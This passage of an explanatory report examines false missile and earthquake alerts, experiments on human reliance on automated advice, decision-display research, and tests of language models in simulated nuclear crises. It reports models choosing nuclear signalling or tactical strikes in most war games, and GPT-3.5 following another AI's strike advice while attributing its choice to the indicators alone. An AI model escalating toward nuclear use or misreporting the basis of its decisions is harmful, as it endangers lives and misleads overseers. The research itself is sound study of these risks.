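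The USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) later gave the preliminary findings. Five stations had sent misleading data. Three had faulty communications between Reno and the processing centers, one had a broken seismometer, and one, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they were not enough.

Five stations seemed to agree, but their reports had only three separate causes. If the software had counted the stations affected by the bad connection as one, it would have had three reports, and with a minimum of four it would not have issued an alarm. This is the same weakness as the faulty chip of 1980, even though engineers had designed this system to require agreement.

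Stations that detected nothing could also have helped reveal the false alarm, because a magnitude 5.9 earthquake would have shaken every working seismometer for many kilometres around. In its account, the USGS does not say whether the software considered quiet stations. The agency plans to change how the software recognises false signals while keeping detection extremely fast. That speed requirement limits how many more stations the software can wait for.

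### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned everyone in the state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. No sensor had reported one. The agency was running a drill that began with a recording containing both "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", according to Senate testimony from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and investigated the alert.

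The officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency who sent the false missile alert believed the threat was real. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm the alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Staff also had no procedure for withdrawing an alert. They took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media and 38 minutes to correct it through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

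Afterwards the agency required two qualified officers to validate every alert and test. It also wrote a template for corrections and told staff to notify supervisors before drills, MPR News (2018) reported.

The two-person rule protects against one officer who mishears a message or presses the wrong button. It gives less protection if both officers hear the same confusing recording, and none against a sensor error. If the military passed on a false satellite report, two careful officers would confirm that the message was genuine and send the alert. Calling the military back would have exposed the mistake in 2018, but it would not expose a faulty satellite unless the person who answered had checked another sensor.

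Nobody can measure the rule's effect from this case, because the agency also stopped running missile drills, which removed the situation that had produced the false alert. If no more false alerts occur, the rule may have played no part in preventing them.

### How far the comparison holds

Engineers can tune a hospital alarm filter because true alarms are common. To be 95 percent confident that a filter suppresses fewer than one true alarm in 100, they need to test it on about 300 true alarms without suppressing any. The 12,671 heart alarms included 1,405 true ones, more than enough for this test. Missile-warning crews have no recorded attacks to test a filter on. But they see missile launches every day, and can use them to measure at least how often each sensor detects a launch and how long the second sensor takes to report it.

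Even a good score on those launches could be misleading, because an enemy who knows the filter's rule can design an attack around it, for example by jamming sensors or disguising a launch as something harmless. Civil filters for natural hazards such as earthquakes don't face this problem, so the share of true alarms they lose is an optimistic estimate of the share a missile-warning filter would lose.

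Responding to a civil alarm also does not change the hazard. Evacuating Waikiki in 1986 cost money and reduced public trust, but it had no effect on the tsunami. But if bombers take off because of a false missile alarm, an opponent may notice and put its own forces on alert. Officers could then mistake that reaction for confirmation of the attack.

The consequences of error differ too. Clifford and colleagues gave a missed heart problem five times the weight of a false alarm, and Japan deliberately issued too many early tsunami warnings rather than too few. The same preference makes sense for low-stakes first steps in missile warning, but a mistaken nuclear launch could do far more harm than a delay. Using a civil threshold for the launch decision would make the system too likely to treat a false alarm as real.

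The engineering faults carry over more directly to missile warning, because a bad connection can occur whatever danger the sensors are built to detect. Missile-warning engineers could reproduce the Nevada failure on an isolated copy of their own system by sending false data through one shared line and counting how many sources then appear to confirm an attack.

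## Experiments on reliance, time pressure and enforced delay

Engineers can tune a filter until it stops most false alarms, but the effect of the remaining ones depends on the people who see them. Researchers study this by giving people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and recording who follows it. A safeguard that slows people down could change how often they accept wrong recommendations, how often they reject right ones, and how much they dislike the tool, so researchers have to measure each effect separately. People who ignored the machine would never accept a wrong recommendation, but they would get no benefit from the right ones.

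### A trusted AI raises a false alarm

The experiment most similar to nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis on AI in nuclear command. Its 113 participants judged five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. An indicator might show nothing abnormal, or a sudden near-silence in communications.

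After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the student controlled its content. For one of these groups, the assessments roughly matched the outcome all four times. For the other, the AI failed once by giving an unreasonably high risk in a calm situation.

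In the fifth crisis the indicators looked calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and advised a strike.

| Group | Chose to strike | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The numbers of people are worked out from the percentages, since only one set of group sizes fits them and adds up to 113. The main result therefore compares 11 people with three. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

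The AI's assessment was based on the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so it gave them no new evidence. But they had only about four seconds to read each indicator, and relying on a program that had been right four times was not obviously foolish. Those four successes were still weak evidence that it was reliable, since a program that is wrong half the time will get four in a row right about once in 16 attempts.

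People with the reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the chance of an attack. Across all five crises, participants tended to choose a strike once their estimate passed about 61 percent, so anyone who adopted the AI's figure of 67 percent was above that threshold.

Most participants (68 percent) had no relevant expertise, and only 9 percent had a military affiliation. The only test scenario concerned striking first, whereas a missile warning raises the question of retaliation. The AI gave an estimate and a recommendation together, so the result cannot show whether leaving out the recommendation would have helped. No group received advice from a human. People might follow a trusted analyst just as readily, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong term.

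The effect in a real crisis could be smaller or larger. Officials with millions of lives at stake might check more carefully than survey participants do. But they would be under much more stress, and they might have had years of good experience with the system instead of four rounds.

The student also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per group. Without AI advice, neither model chose to strike in the last crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 chose to strike nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine decisions to strike, its explanation did not mention the advice and described the indicators themselves as alarming, although it had never chosen to strike on the same indicators without the advice.

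Both models are now several generations old, so newer models need to be tested separately in crisis games. The result still illustrates that one AI's agreement with another is not independent confirmation if it received the other's verdict as part of its input. The student recommended running such systems in parallel, without letting either read the other's output.

### Practising with a machine that fails

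Participants who had seen the AI fail chose to strike about as rarely as those who had no AI. If this works outside a survey, showing people the AI's failures would be a safeguard that is easy to adopt. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews research from aviation, medicine and nuclear safety and reports a similar but weaker benefit for pilots. Training them with deliberate failures reduces over-reliance more than warning them about failures, but does not eliminate it.

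Warnings may be less effective because people misjudge how they will behave. In one research programme that Stein describes, pilots said that they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator.

Overreliance can grow as the machine improves. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which users check less and less because the system is nearly always right. Falcone and colleagues expected something similar among missile-warning crews, whereas Soviet officers seem to have learned to doubt their equipment because it often failed. Deliberate failures in training might teach the same doubt without making the real equipment less reliable.

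The student's experiment does not show how far this training would carry over. During practice, the AI exaggerated the risk in a calm situation, and it made the same kind of error in the test a few minutes later. Participants may have learned to distrust that particular output without becoming better at checking. It is also unknown whether the lesson would last for months.

A military would worry most about crews dismissing true alarms. The experiment did not test a case in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that the other indicators had not yet revealed, so it cannot show how many participants would have dismissed such a warning. Training for warning crews would need to mix true alarms with false ones, and instructors would need to count both the true alarms that crews dismiss and the false ones they accept.

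Adding more people may not be enough either. According to Stein, teams in one line of experiments were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation failed to flag. A sense of personal accountability reduced errors, but following procedure alone did not give the same protection. American duty officers confer about ambiguous warnings, but they will catch a machine's mistake only if one of them feels responsible for checking the machine's output.

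### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

A much larger experiment used a task closer to air defence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used details such as the shape of the tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

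After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. They gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and no advice came in about one round in nine. Participants were told either that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training, or that its testing and training were still under way.

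Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The human analyst persuaded people more often than the AI when the advisers were well tested, but the AI did so more often when they were still in testing. This makes the lack of a human adviser in the North Korea experiment a more serious gap.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People in the middle of the index were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with a predicted chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent at the bottom and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpreted this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

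The curve is weaker evidence about mistakes than it appears, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Few people were also near the top of the index, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The statistical models explained at most about 2 percent of the variation in who changed an answer.

People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answer more often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got every round right. Officers who can read raw sensor data well may therefore depend less on the software's assessment, which is a reason to keep officers in practice at reading it.

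Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so time pressure, poor evidence or both could explain the increase.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

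The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent, but the rounds counted seem to include those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for a cadet and 18 percent for a civilian, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

Military training may explain part of this gap, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove this. The cadets were all at one American academy in 2025, while the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier in nine countries. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, whereas this made almost no difference to the civilians. A plain label saying that software is still in testing might therefore be a useful safeguard for trained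 officers.

It is less clear whether the cadets' caution had a downside. Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgement over a machine's even when the machine is more reliable.

Those figures probably exaggerate the aversion. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, 1,180 in all, and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 519. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is too many to include only those where the AI disagreed with the cadet's first answer, since random advice would disagree only about half the time. So a cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. The civilian totals fit the same pattern. Kahn and colleagues did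 caution that their measure could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

They also cited the shooting down of Iran Air 655 as a case of algorithm aversion. That does not fit Fogarty's investigation very well, because the crew trusted one another's reports rather than considering the machine's assessment and overruling it.

Professionals also follow bad advice. In 6 to 11 percent of cases in the medical experiments that Stein reviews, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after consulting a decision aid. In one large trial, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. A warning tool with a good average record could therefore do serious harm in the rare cases when it fails.

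Neither identification experiment could test the opposite error, in which people miss something because the machine gave no warning, since participants had no chance to reconsider in rounds without advice. A hold on escalation makes this error more relevant, because officers might think the software has found nothing when it is waiting for confirmation.

### A missile warning in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, tried to reproduce more of the pressure on a president. In their virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, the participant plays a president facing a missile attack warning. A Guardian reporter described trying it in an article that ISPR reposted as *'15 minutes to save the world'*. Sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, which were assessed with high confidence to be heading for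 the United States, most likely for missile silos. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide carrying the launch plans said nothing.

Participants have 15 minutes to choose how to respond, and the retaliatory strikes they can choose would kill between 5 million and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, published by Kütt's institute, IFSH. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, says that Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

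*Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when they had heard that the data were uncertain or that the alarm might be false. Riles relays Weiner's explanation that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets rather than human lives.

If the figure is right, a label reading "unconfirmed" may not restrain a president who believes that the missile silos are about to be destroyed. But Riles gives no sample size and no separate figure for people who weren't cautioned about a false alarm, so the caution might have prevented many launches or none. Her summary also doesn't compare these results with those of people who had longer to decide, so it doesn't show whether the short deadline caused the launches.

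Weiner and Kütt describe their work as one experiment and two controlled observations. In a seminar abstract published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they conclude that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide when facing an incoming strike. They deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive, with release delayed until December 2025 (Weiner and Kütt 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*). The transcripts could let other researchers check what participants did after hearing that the alarm might be false.

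The options offered may also have influenced the result. Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, lists an unpublished manuscript by Weiner, Kütt and others on how the set of choices affects decisions in a nuclear crisis. A president who sees a page of strike plans may feel that choosing none of them is a failure to decide. Software that supports a hold could list "wait for the radar report" as an option and show the minutes remaining beside it.

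### Making people wait or decide first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested enforced delay in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment with 199 people. Participants picked lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to wait before its advice appeared, some had to make their own choice first, and others saw the advice only if they asked for it. As a group, these three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed the advice with an explanation.

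Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. In a command post, officers under pressure may look for ways around a safeguard they dislike, which could compromise safety. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment is only distant evidence about missile warning, because participants were choosing ingredients, with no enemy and no deadline measured in minutes.

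In both aircraft experiments, participants also had to answer before they saw any advice. Because every participant followed that order, the results cannot show whether it helped. In the North Korea experiment, people saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and a larger share followed a false alarm, but the tasks and participants differed too much from those in the aircraft experiments to tell whether the order was the reason.

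Requiring an officer to record a judgement of the sensor data before seeing the software's score would be easier to add to a warning display than a fixed wait. The rest of the conference would then have one opinion that the software had not influenced, which they could compare with the machine's result. However, a first judgement can also be wrong, and an officer who has just committed to one may be reluctant to change it when the machine is right.

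Experiments on risky choices give some idea of what time pressure does by itself. In one set that Stein summarises, both time pressure and delay changed how much risk people took, and choices were less noisy with a delay. In another, time pressure had little effect when people could only gain, but it affected choices that involved possible losses and made people more sensitive to how the options were worded. Every option in a nuclear crisis involves possible losses, so the wording of an alarm may matter more when people have less time to think about it.

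In experiments like these, the evidence stays the same while people wait, so any benefit has to come from more careful thought. The experiments therefore leave out the main benefit of waiting during a missile warning, which is getting a report from a second sensor, and the main drawback, which is losing time if the attack is real.

The balance between accepting fewer false alarms and rejecting more real ones depends on the share of alarms that are real. Suppose, using invented rates, that a delay cut the share of false alarms officers accept from 10 to 5 percent but raised the share of real alarms they reject from 20 to 30 percent. In the earlier example, a single alarm had about a 0.1 percent chance of being real in calm times and about 50 percent in a severe crisis.

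| Out of 1,000 alarms | Calm times | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 1 | 500 |
| False alarms no longer accepted | 50 | 25 |
| Additional real alarms rejected | 0.1 | 50 |

In calm times the delay would prevent about 500 mistakes for each one it caused. In the severe crisis it would cause two for each one it prevented. It might still be worthwhile in the crisis if the mistakes it prevented were much more harmful than those it caused. The delay would look equally good in both conditions in an experiment that counted only wrong recommendations.

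A time gate stops people from acting on an alarm until a set time has passed. None of these experiments tested one in a warning task. The North Korea experiment had a warning and a deadline but no enforced wait, while Buçinca and her colleagues enforced a wait in a task unrelated to warning. Militaries may have run such tests without publishing them.

The length of the wait would also matter. In the invented case Falcone and colleagues describe, a sergeant has less than two minutes to report an alert, so a one-minute gate would take more than half that time. The same gate would take an eighth of the time for a president who has eight minutes between the first radar report and the last launch order. Gates at several steps would take more time still.

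## Experiments on showing benign explanations beside the threat

A display that lists harmless causes beside the threatening one could prompt officers to ask what else might have caused an alarm. The closest precedent is Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme the US Navy started after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Its evidence comes from air-defence crews, who have to judge many aircraft at once, whereas missile-warning officers usually deal with one alarm at a time.

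### The Navy's panel of evidence

The researchers first recorded the mistakes officers made with ordinary displays. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes a test of six pairs of officers, each a captain and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. Each pair worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 suspicious contacts in each. They took only half the actions their rules required and made 14 serious errors on average, apparently per scenario. Some forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, or confused it with another. In such tests, officers also stuck to their first judgement of a contact whatever they learned later. A list of other explanations ought to correct this mistake.

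The team then designed a new screen with several panels. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes one panel called "basis for assessment". For a selected aircraft, it showed the software's judgement (threat or non-threat) and three lists: the evidence for that judgement, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer had to accept to agree with it. Officers could compare this with the case for the other judgement.

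The list of assumptions may be the most useful part for missile warning. To call an aircraft a threat, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption on the screen, the officer could think of sending a friendly aircraft to check.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team played two peacekeeping scenarios with the display and two without it, making 32 runs in all. The scenarios presented many ambiguous aircraft in a short time.

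| Measure | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings, and aiming a fire-control radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |

Officers defended their ships more often, which is encouraging because a panel listing reasons for doubt might have made them hesitate. But a simpler explanation for the increase is that another panel showed them which actions were due and when. Morrison and colleagues could not measure each panel's effect separately.

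Officers mostly used the panels designed for quick decisions. An earlier analysis of Navy crews helps explain why. When the crews assessed a situation, 87 percent of their exchanges of information involved matching it to a familiar pattern. Only 12 percent involved constructing an explanation for the evidence, which is the kind of thinking the evidence panel supports.

The officers rated that panel highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, and said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. These ratings are opinions from people who had just tried the display. Morrison and colleagues do not report how many wrongful engagements occurred with and without it.

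Counting wrongful engagements in 32 runs would have given very little evidence of whether the new display reduced them. In the earlier test with ordinary displays, officers wrongly engaged only two aircraft in 24 runs. Both engagements were counted as wrongful because the officers had skipped steps such as identifying or warning the aircraft, and firing may still have been justified. At that rate, the 16 runs without the new display would have produced about one wrongful engagement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the rate, the Navy would have needed roughly 500 runs with the new display and 500 without.

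The scenarios also made wrongful engagements hard to define. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that the programme's scenarios had no right or wrong outcome, because the suspicious aircraft flew away at the end. This was realistic, since pilots often approach warships only to harass them. But without a right outcome, researchers had to score how officers reached a decision, for instance whether they used every source of information, instead of whether the decision was correct.

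The programme's last experiment was meant to be larger. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams using ordinary displays with eight that had the new display and about five and a half hours of extra training. Changing both at once would make it hard to tell whether the display or the training had caused any improvement. The plan also included tracking the tactical action officer's eyes, which would show whether the officer read the evidence against a threat before deciding.

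### Scoring several explanations at once

Intelligence agencies have a more formal method for considering several explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. An analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

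The table might look like this four minutes into the false alarm in which one satellite reported sunlight on cloud as five missile launches. A plus means consistent and a minus means inconsistent.

| Evidence | Attack | Sunlight on cloud | Processing fault | Test launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1: heat like that of five engines | + | + | + | + |
| Minute 1: no notice of a test | + | + | + | − |
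| Minute 3: second satellite has a clear view and detects nothing | − | + | + | − |
| Minute 4: replay on a separate computer shows the same heat | + | + | − | + |
| **Evidence against** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Sunlight comes out as the best explanation, which is correct. The table also shows that the first row is useless for choosing between the explanations, because they all fit it. An officer looking only for signs of an attack might have found that row the most convincing.

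However, the scoring has a serious weakness in that it ignores how probable each explanation was before the alarm. At minute 1, attack, sunlight and a processing fault are tied at zero. If sunlight causes such an alarm in one hour out of 1,000 and an attack occurs in one out of a million, sunlight is about 1,000 times more likely, but the scores don't reflect this. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out that the method's results differ from those of Bayes' rule when some explanations are much more probable than others from the start. This is almost always the case in missile warning.

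The method also gives every minus the same weight, however strong or weak the evidence. At minute 4, an attack and a processing fault have one minus each. The minus against an attack should weigh more if it comes from a good sensor with a clear view, because such a sensor would rarely miss five missiles. Software checks can miss faults, as the Soviet crew's check did in 1983. The method would also treat two rows of evidence from the same faulty satellite as two independent pieces of evidence.

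Most experiments have found little benefit. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less coherent, meaning that they broke basic rules such as adding up to 100 percent.

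Dhami and colleagues analysed how the 50 analysts in the same experiment used their information, and found that those using the method were less likely to consider base rates. Because both papers draw on one experiment, the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

Other researchers got similar results with different tasks. Whitesmith (2019) found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received evidence. Order would matter in missile warning because the satellite alarm nearly always comes first. Karvetski and Mandel used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and also found no advantage (*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, 2020).

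The layout of the table may matter. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found less confirmation bias when the explanations ran down the side and the evidence across the top, the reverse of the standard layout. A person reading along a row then sees all the evidence about one explanation. This favours a warning display with one row per cause, but other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. In a second study, most of the professional analysts showed no confirmation bias, so the method may have had little to correct.

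Official guides in the United States and Britain still recommend the method, and its supporters believe it encourages critical thinking. They can fairly reply that the experiments mostly tested whether people assigned accurate probabilities, which is only one purpose of the table. A written table also lets a colleague see which explanations an analyst considered and challenge a particular mark. A 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues found less confirmation bias among people using the method, but only among those without professional experience of analysis.

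Supporters also reasonably object that tasks with known probabilities are unlike ordinary intelligence work. But a missile alarm is more like those tasks than most intelligence questions are, because it has a fairly short list of possible causes and engineers can estimate how often some of them occur. The disappointing results, especially the finding about base rates, are therefore quite relevant to warning officers.

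### Evidence without a recommendation

The Navy researchers distinguished between a command display, which tells an officer what to do, and a status display, which shows the information behind a possible action. An officer told to "engage" has to work backwards to find the reasons for it. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with status displays. In their own trials of early versions, officers wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

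In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller made a similar proposal, which he called evaluative AI. A person chooses a hypothesis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. Miller was concerned that people who receive a recommendation tend to accept or reject it without working through the problem themselves. The Navy's display only partly met this standard, because it showed the software's own judgement along with the evidence.

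Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 by asking people to judge house prices. People who saw evidence for and against each possible answer made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also relied on it slightly less when it was right. In missile warning, which is a very different task, that could mean dismissing a correct warning.

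Le and colleagues scored evidence with a method that avoids some of the weaknesses of pluses and minuses. The method divides the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The logarithm of that ratio is the score, and scores for independent pieces of evidence can be added. With base-10 logarithms, a score of 1 multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by ten, and a score of −1 divides them by ten.

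With the error rates from the earlier sensor example, an alarm from one sensor and no detection by an independent one give these scores:

| | Calm times | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (one in a million, or one in 1,000) | −6 | −3 |
| First sensor reports an attack | +3 | +3 |
| Second sensor, with a clear view, detects nothing | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −5 | −2 |
| Odds of an attack | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 100 |

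The base rate has its own row, so officers cannot overlook it, and strong evidence counts for more than weak evidence. But the scores are only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate them. If the display showed "−5" without explaining how it was calculated, officers would just have another confidence score to accept or reject.

### How the length of the list affects belief

Adding harmless causes to a display can make an attack seem less likely even if none of them is new to the officer. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how. A person judges the probability of an attack by comparing how much support there seems to be for it with the support for everything else:

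judged probability of an attack = support for an attack ÷ (support for an attack + support for other causes)

Describing a category in detail usually increases its apparent support, because the details bring to mind possibilities that a general label does not. Suppose an officer gives an attack a support of 1 and "a harmless cause" a support of 4. The judged probability of an attack is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. If the display instead lists sunlight, a fault, exercise data and a test launch, and the officer gives each a support of 2, the judged probability falls to 1 ÷ 9, or 11 percent, even though the sensors have detected nothing new.

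Training in analysis of competing hypotheses does not seem to remove this effect. Mandel and colleagues found that breaking a possibility into parts influenced the judgements of both trained and untrained analysts.

A short list can mislead people too. In an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Officers who see "something else" in the last row of a warning display may similarly underestimate how much it covers.

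Whether a longer list helps therefore depends on the situation. In calm times, a single alarm in the example has a 0.1 percent chance of being real, so lowering an officer's estimate from 20 to 11 percent brings it closer to the truth. In a severe crisis, when the chance is about 50 percent, the same change makes the estimate worse. An attack can also seem more likely if the display splits it into several types, such as a strike on missile silos and a strike on Washington.

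Designers could limit the problem by settling the list of causes in peacetime, so that nobody can change the balance by adding rows during a crisis. They could also group the causes under "attack" and "no attack" and show how often past alarms fell into each group. Officers would then have a starting point that does not depend on the number of rows.

Reading the list also takes time. The table of causes proposed earlier for the alarm over five missiles contains about 160 words, which takes 40 seconds to read at four words a second. That is a twelfth of the president's eight minutes after the first radar report, but more than a third of the time the sergeant in Falcone and colleagues' invented case has to report an alert. The Iranian operator who fired on flight 752 did so about 45 seconds after detecting it, and reading a table of this length would have taken nearly all of that time.

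Navy officers found text-heavy panels harder to use than those that gave a quick view of an aircraft's status, location and priority. A warning display could first show only the possible causes and the check that would confirm or rule out each one, which takes about 20 seconds to read. Officers could open the rest of the evidence if they had time.

### What a decisive test would measure

A test for missile warning would have to include simulated attacks as well as false alarms, to show whether a display of benign explanations helps officers distinguish attacks from harmless events or only makes them more sceptical. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates these two effects.

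The theory measures the ability to tell the two apart with a number called d′. To calculate it, researchers convert the share of real alarms escalated and the share of false alarms escalated into positions on a normal curve, then subtract the second from the first. These results are invented:

| | Real alarms escalated | False alarms escalated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
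| Benign explanations make officers more sceptical | 80% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Benign explanations improve their judgement | 90% | 24% | 2.0 |

False escalations fall by the same amount in the second and third rows, so the two results would look the same in an experiment that counted only false escalations. In the second row, officers have only raised their standard of evidence, which an instruction to be more careful might have achieved without a new display.

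Warning officers would judge simulated alarms under real reporting deadlines with one of several displays:

- the alarm alone
- the alarm with unrelated text of the same length, to measure the cost of reading
- the alarm with a short list of harmless causes and the evidence for and against each
- the same evidence with a longer list, to measure the effect of length

Researchers would record each officer's decision, estimated probability of an attack and how long the officer took to report. They would also record whether the officer asked for the observation that could settle the question, such as a view from another satellite. Some of the simulated attacks should resemble a harmless event, because an enemy who knew about the display might use such an event as cover.

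The sample would have to be large. Suppose officers dismissed 5 percent of real attacks with the ordinary display and 10 percent with the list of benign explanations. An experiment would need about 430 simulated attacks per display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase. Forty-three officers could judge ten attacks each, but one officer's decisions tend to resemble one another, so the experiment would need more than 430.

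The share of alarms that represent real attacks would also affect the results. If half the simulated alarms did, officers would soon learn to expect an attack far more often than they should on an ordinary shift. Researchers could run some sessions with many false alarms and only an occasional attack, but they would need many more hours of testing to collect enough attacks to analyze.

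## Tests of AI models as warning analysts

A hold on escalation and a table of harmless causes both depend on software that can recognize ambiguous data, and independent confirmation depends on the software not repeating other sources' mistakes. Researchers have tested large language models in several kinds of simulated nuclear crisis, but mostly to see how they would respond to a threat. Judging whether the threat is real is a different skill, and the evidence on it is less direct.

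### Twenty-one simulated crises

The best-known test is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

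The study's best-known figure is 95 percent, which Payne uses for two different things. Payne writes in one passage that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95 percent of games, and in another that 95 percent of games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. Among press accounts, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first meaning, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses the second. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* applies the figure first to strikes and later to signalling.

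Both claims can be true, since 20 games out of 21 is 95 percent. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling, so it must be the one without a strike. But the number of games with strikes may be too high, because Payne counted every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on his scale, and two of the higher actions are threats against cities. He mentions three such threats that apparently came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

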